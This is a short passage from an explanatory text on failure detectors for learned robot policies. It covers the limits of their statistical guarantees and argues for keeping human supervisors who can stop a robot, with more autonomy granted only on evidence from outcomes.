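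A detector's statistical guarantee may also cover less than a designer needs. *SAFE* sets its alarm threshold from successful attempts, which limits false alarms under certain assumptions but does not limit missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guarantees for its own detector would require both successful and failed attempts. That detector also catches failures only as they happen, which may be soon enough for an arm that can stop and ask for help, but not for a car already in the oncoming lane.

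A robot trained on outcomes still needs a supervisor. It gets no outcome data from crossings that its supervisor always refuses, and people notice hazards that its sensors miss, as Basich and colleagues argue in defence of their definition of competence. A designer can keep the benefit of people noticing these hazards by letting a refusal stop the robot, while requiring evidence from outcomes before giving it more autonomy.
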